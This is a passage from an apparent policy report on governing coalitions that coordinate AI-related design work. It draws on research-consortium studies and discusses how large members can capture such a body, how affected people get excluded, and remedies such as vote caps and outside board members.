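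Consortia did better when their members had more to learn from each other and when they concentrated on basic research. They did somewhat worse when members sold competing products, though this result was less robust. This may be because a company gains little from a cheaper way to make something if its rivals get it too. Branstetter and Sakakibara had ratings of how basic the research was for only 53 consortia, and patent counts don't measure how useful the inventions were.

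*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found that companies that joined a consortium often became more productive at research and also spent more on it, whereas SEMATECH's members seem to have spent less. The difference may be due to the choice of members, since the Japanese government often brought together companies that had complementary skills and were not direct rivals. Members' total research spending is therefore a poor test of whether a coordinating body works.

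These results are moderately encouraging for design projects, which rarely sell competing products. Their shared questions, such as how to identify an agent's operator, also resemble basic research more than product development. But Branstetter and Sakakibara judged how much companies could learn from each other largely by how similar their technologies were. A lawyer and an economist have less expertise in common than two electronics companies do, which again suggests that links between disciplines will be harder to make than links within them.

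### Capture and exclusion

Large members can steer a coordinating body toward their own interests without breaking any rule, because they have the staff to attend every meeting and write the first draft of every document. The signatories of the language commitment include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, whose models the coalition's benchmarks will presumably test. Each would benefit from a benchmark on which its own model does well. Groups that work on African and Indian languages, such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat, have also signed, and the coalition could give them the final say on what counts as a correct answer.

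Founders can also keep control after a body has grown. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 members and a steering committee of five organisations. Three of the five, the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty and Ergo Impact, were founded or co-founded by people who also co-founded the coalition. Such overlap is to be expected in a new organisation and does not show how the committee behaves, but other members will eventually want to know how they can join the committee.

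Exclusion can be deliberate, as when SEMATECH, which admitted only US-owned companies, turned down Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988. More often, nobody thinks to invite the people a design will affect. For example, the Indians who lost food rations when an identity check failed were not running a project, so they would not qualify for a coordinating body that admits only projects.

Open membership largely prevents large members from deliberately shutting out their critics, and publishing the reasons for decisions lets outsiders see whom each decision favours. These rules seem less effective against capture. Suppose a funder supports 15 of the 40 projects, and all 15 vote the way they think the funder would like. The funder then needs only six of the other 25 votes for a majority, even though membership is open and every vote is public. To limit this, members could declare who funds them,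 and the rules could cap the combined votes of projects that share a funder.

Publishing decisions also helps only people who have time to read them. The illustrative budget therefore includes $4,000 for each of five outside board members, some of whom should be people who depend on the services that the designs would change. Because they would be easy to outvote, the body could give any two of them the right to delay a change to the common format for a month and to demand a written answer to their objection.
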